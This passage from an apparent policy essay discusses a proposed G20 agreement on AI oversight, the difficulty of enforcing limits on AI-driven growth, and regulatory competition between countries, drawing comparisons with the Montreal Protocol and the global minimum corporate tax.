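Britain has proposed an agreement that might be a first step. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. It has four parts:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
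- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these sets a limit on output or on computing. The principle behind them, that humans must always keep control, comes closest because it could lead to rules against fully automated AI research. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants international agreement before it passes its own AI law. A government that fears losing investment has reason to wait for others, but if every government waits, none will pass a law.

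The G20 countries produce about 85% of world output, but G20 agreements are not binding. Even if all of these countries limited their growth to 3% a year, the countries producing the other 15% could grow by 30% a year and reach half of world output in about seven and a half years, provided they could trade freely. An agreement to limit growth would therefore need a way to pressure countries that did not join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, and eventually every country joined. But giving up most of the gains from AI would cost far more than replacing those chemicals, which had fairly cheap substitutes.

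The global minimum tax on companies may be a closer comparison. The average corporate tax rate had fallen from about 40% in 1980 to under 25% as countries competed for investment. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum of 15%. The agreement survived, but in January 2026 they exempted companies based in the United States, its largest participant, from most of the tax.

Competition over safety rules could do more harm than competition over taxes, because an accident in one country can harm all the others. As an invented example, suppose a zone earns $10 billion a year by hosting untested AI systems, with a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs the world $5 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $50 billion a year, which leaves it $40 billion worse off after counting the zone's earnings. If only 1% of the damage falls on the zone, its own expected cost is $0.5 billion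 a year, so it still gains from hosting the systems. Any country that keeps the profits but bears only part of the damage has a reason to choose rules that are too loose.

Competition between jurisdictions can favor predictable or stricter rules. Companies register in Delaware largely because its judges know business law well and decide cases predictably, and the United Arab Emirates accepted stricter security terms to get better chips. A country that wanted to host AI for decades might attract more investors and foreign customers with rules they trusted than with almost no rules.
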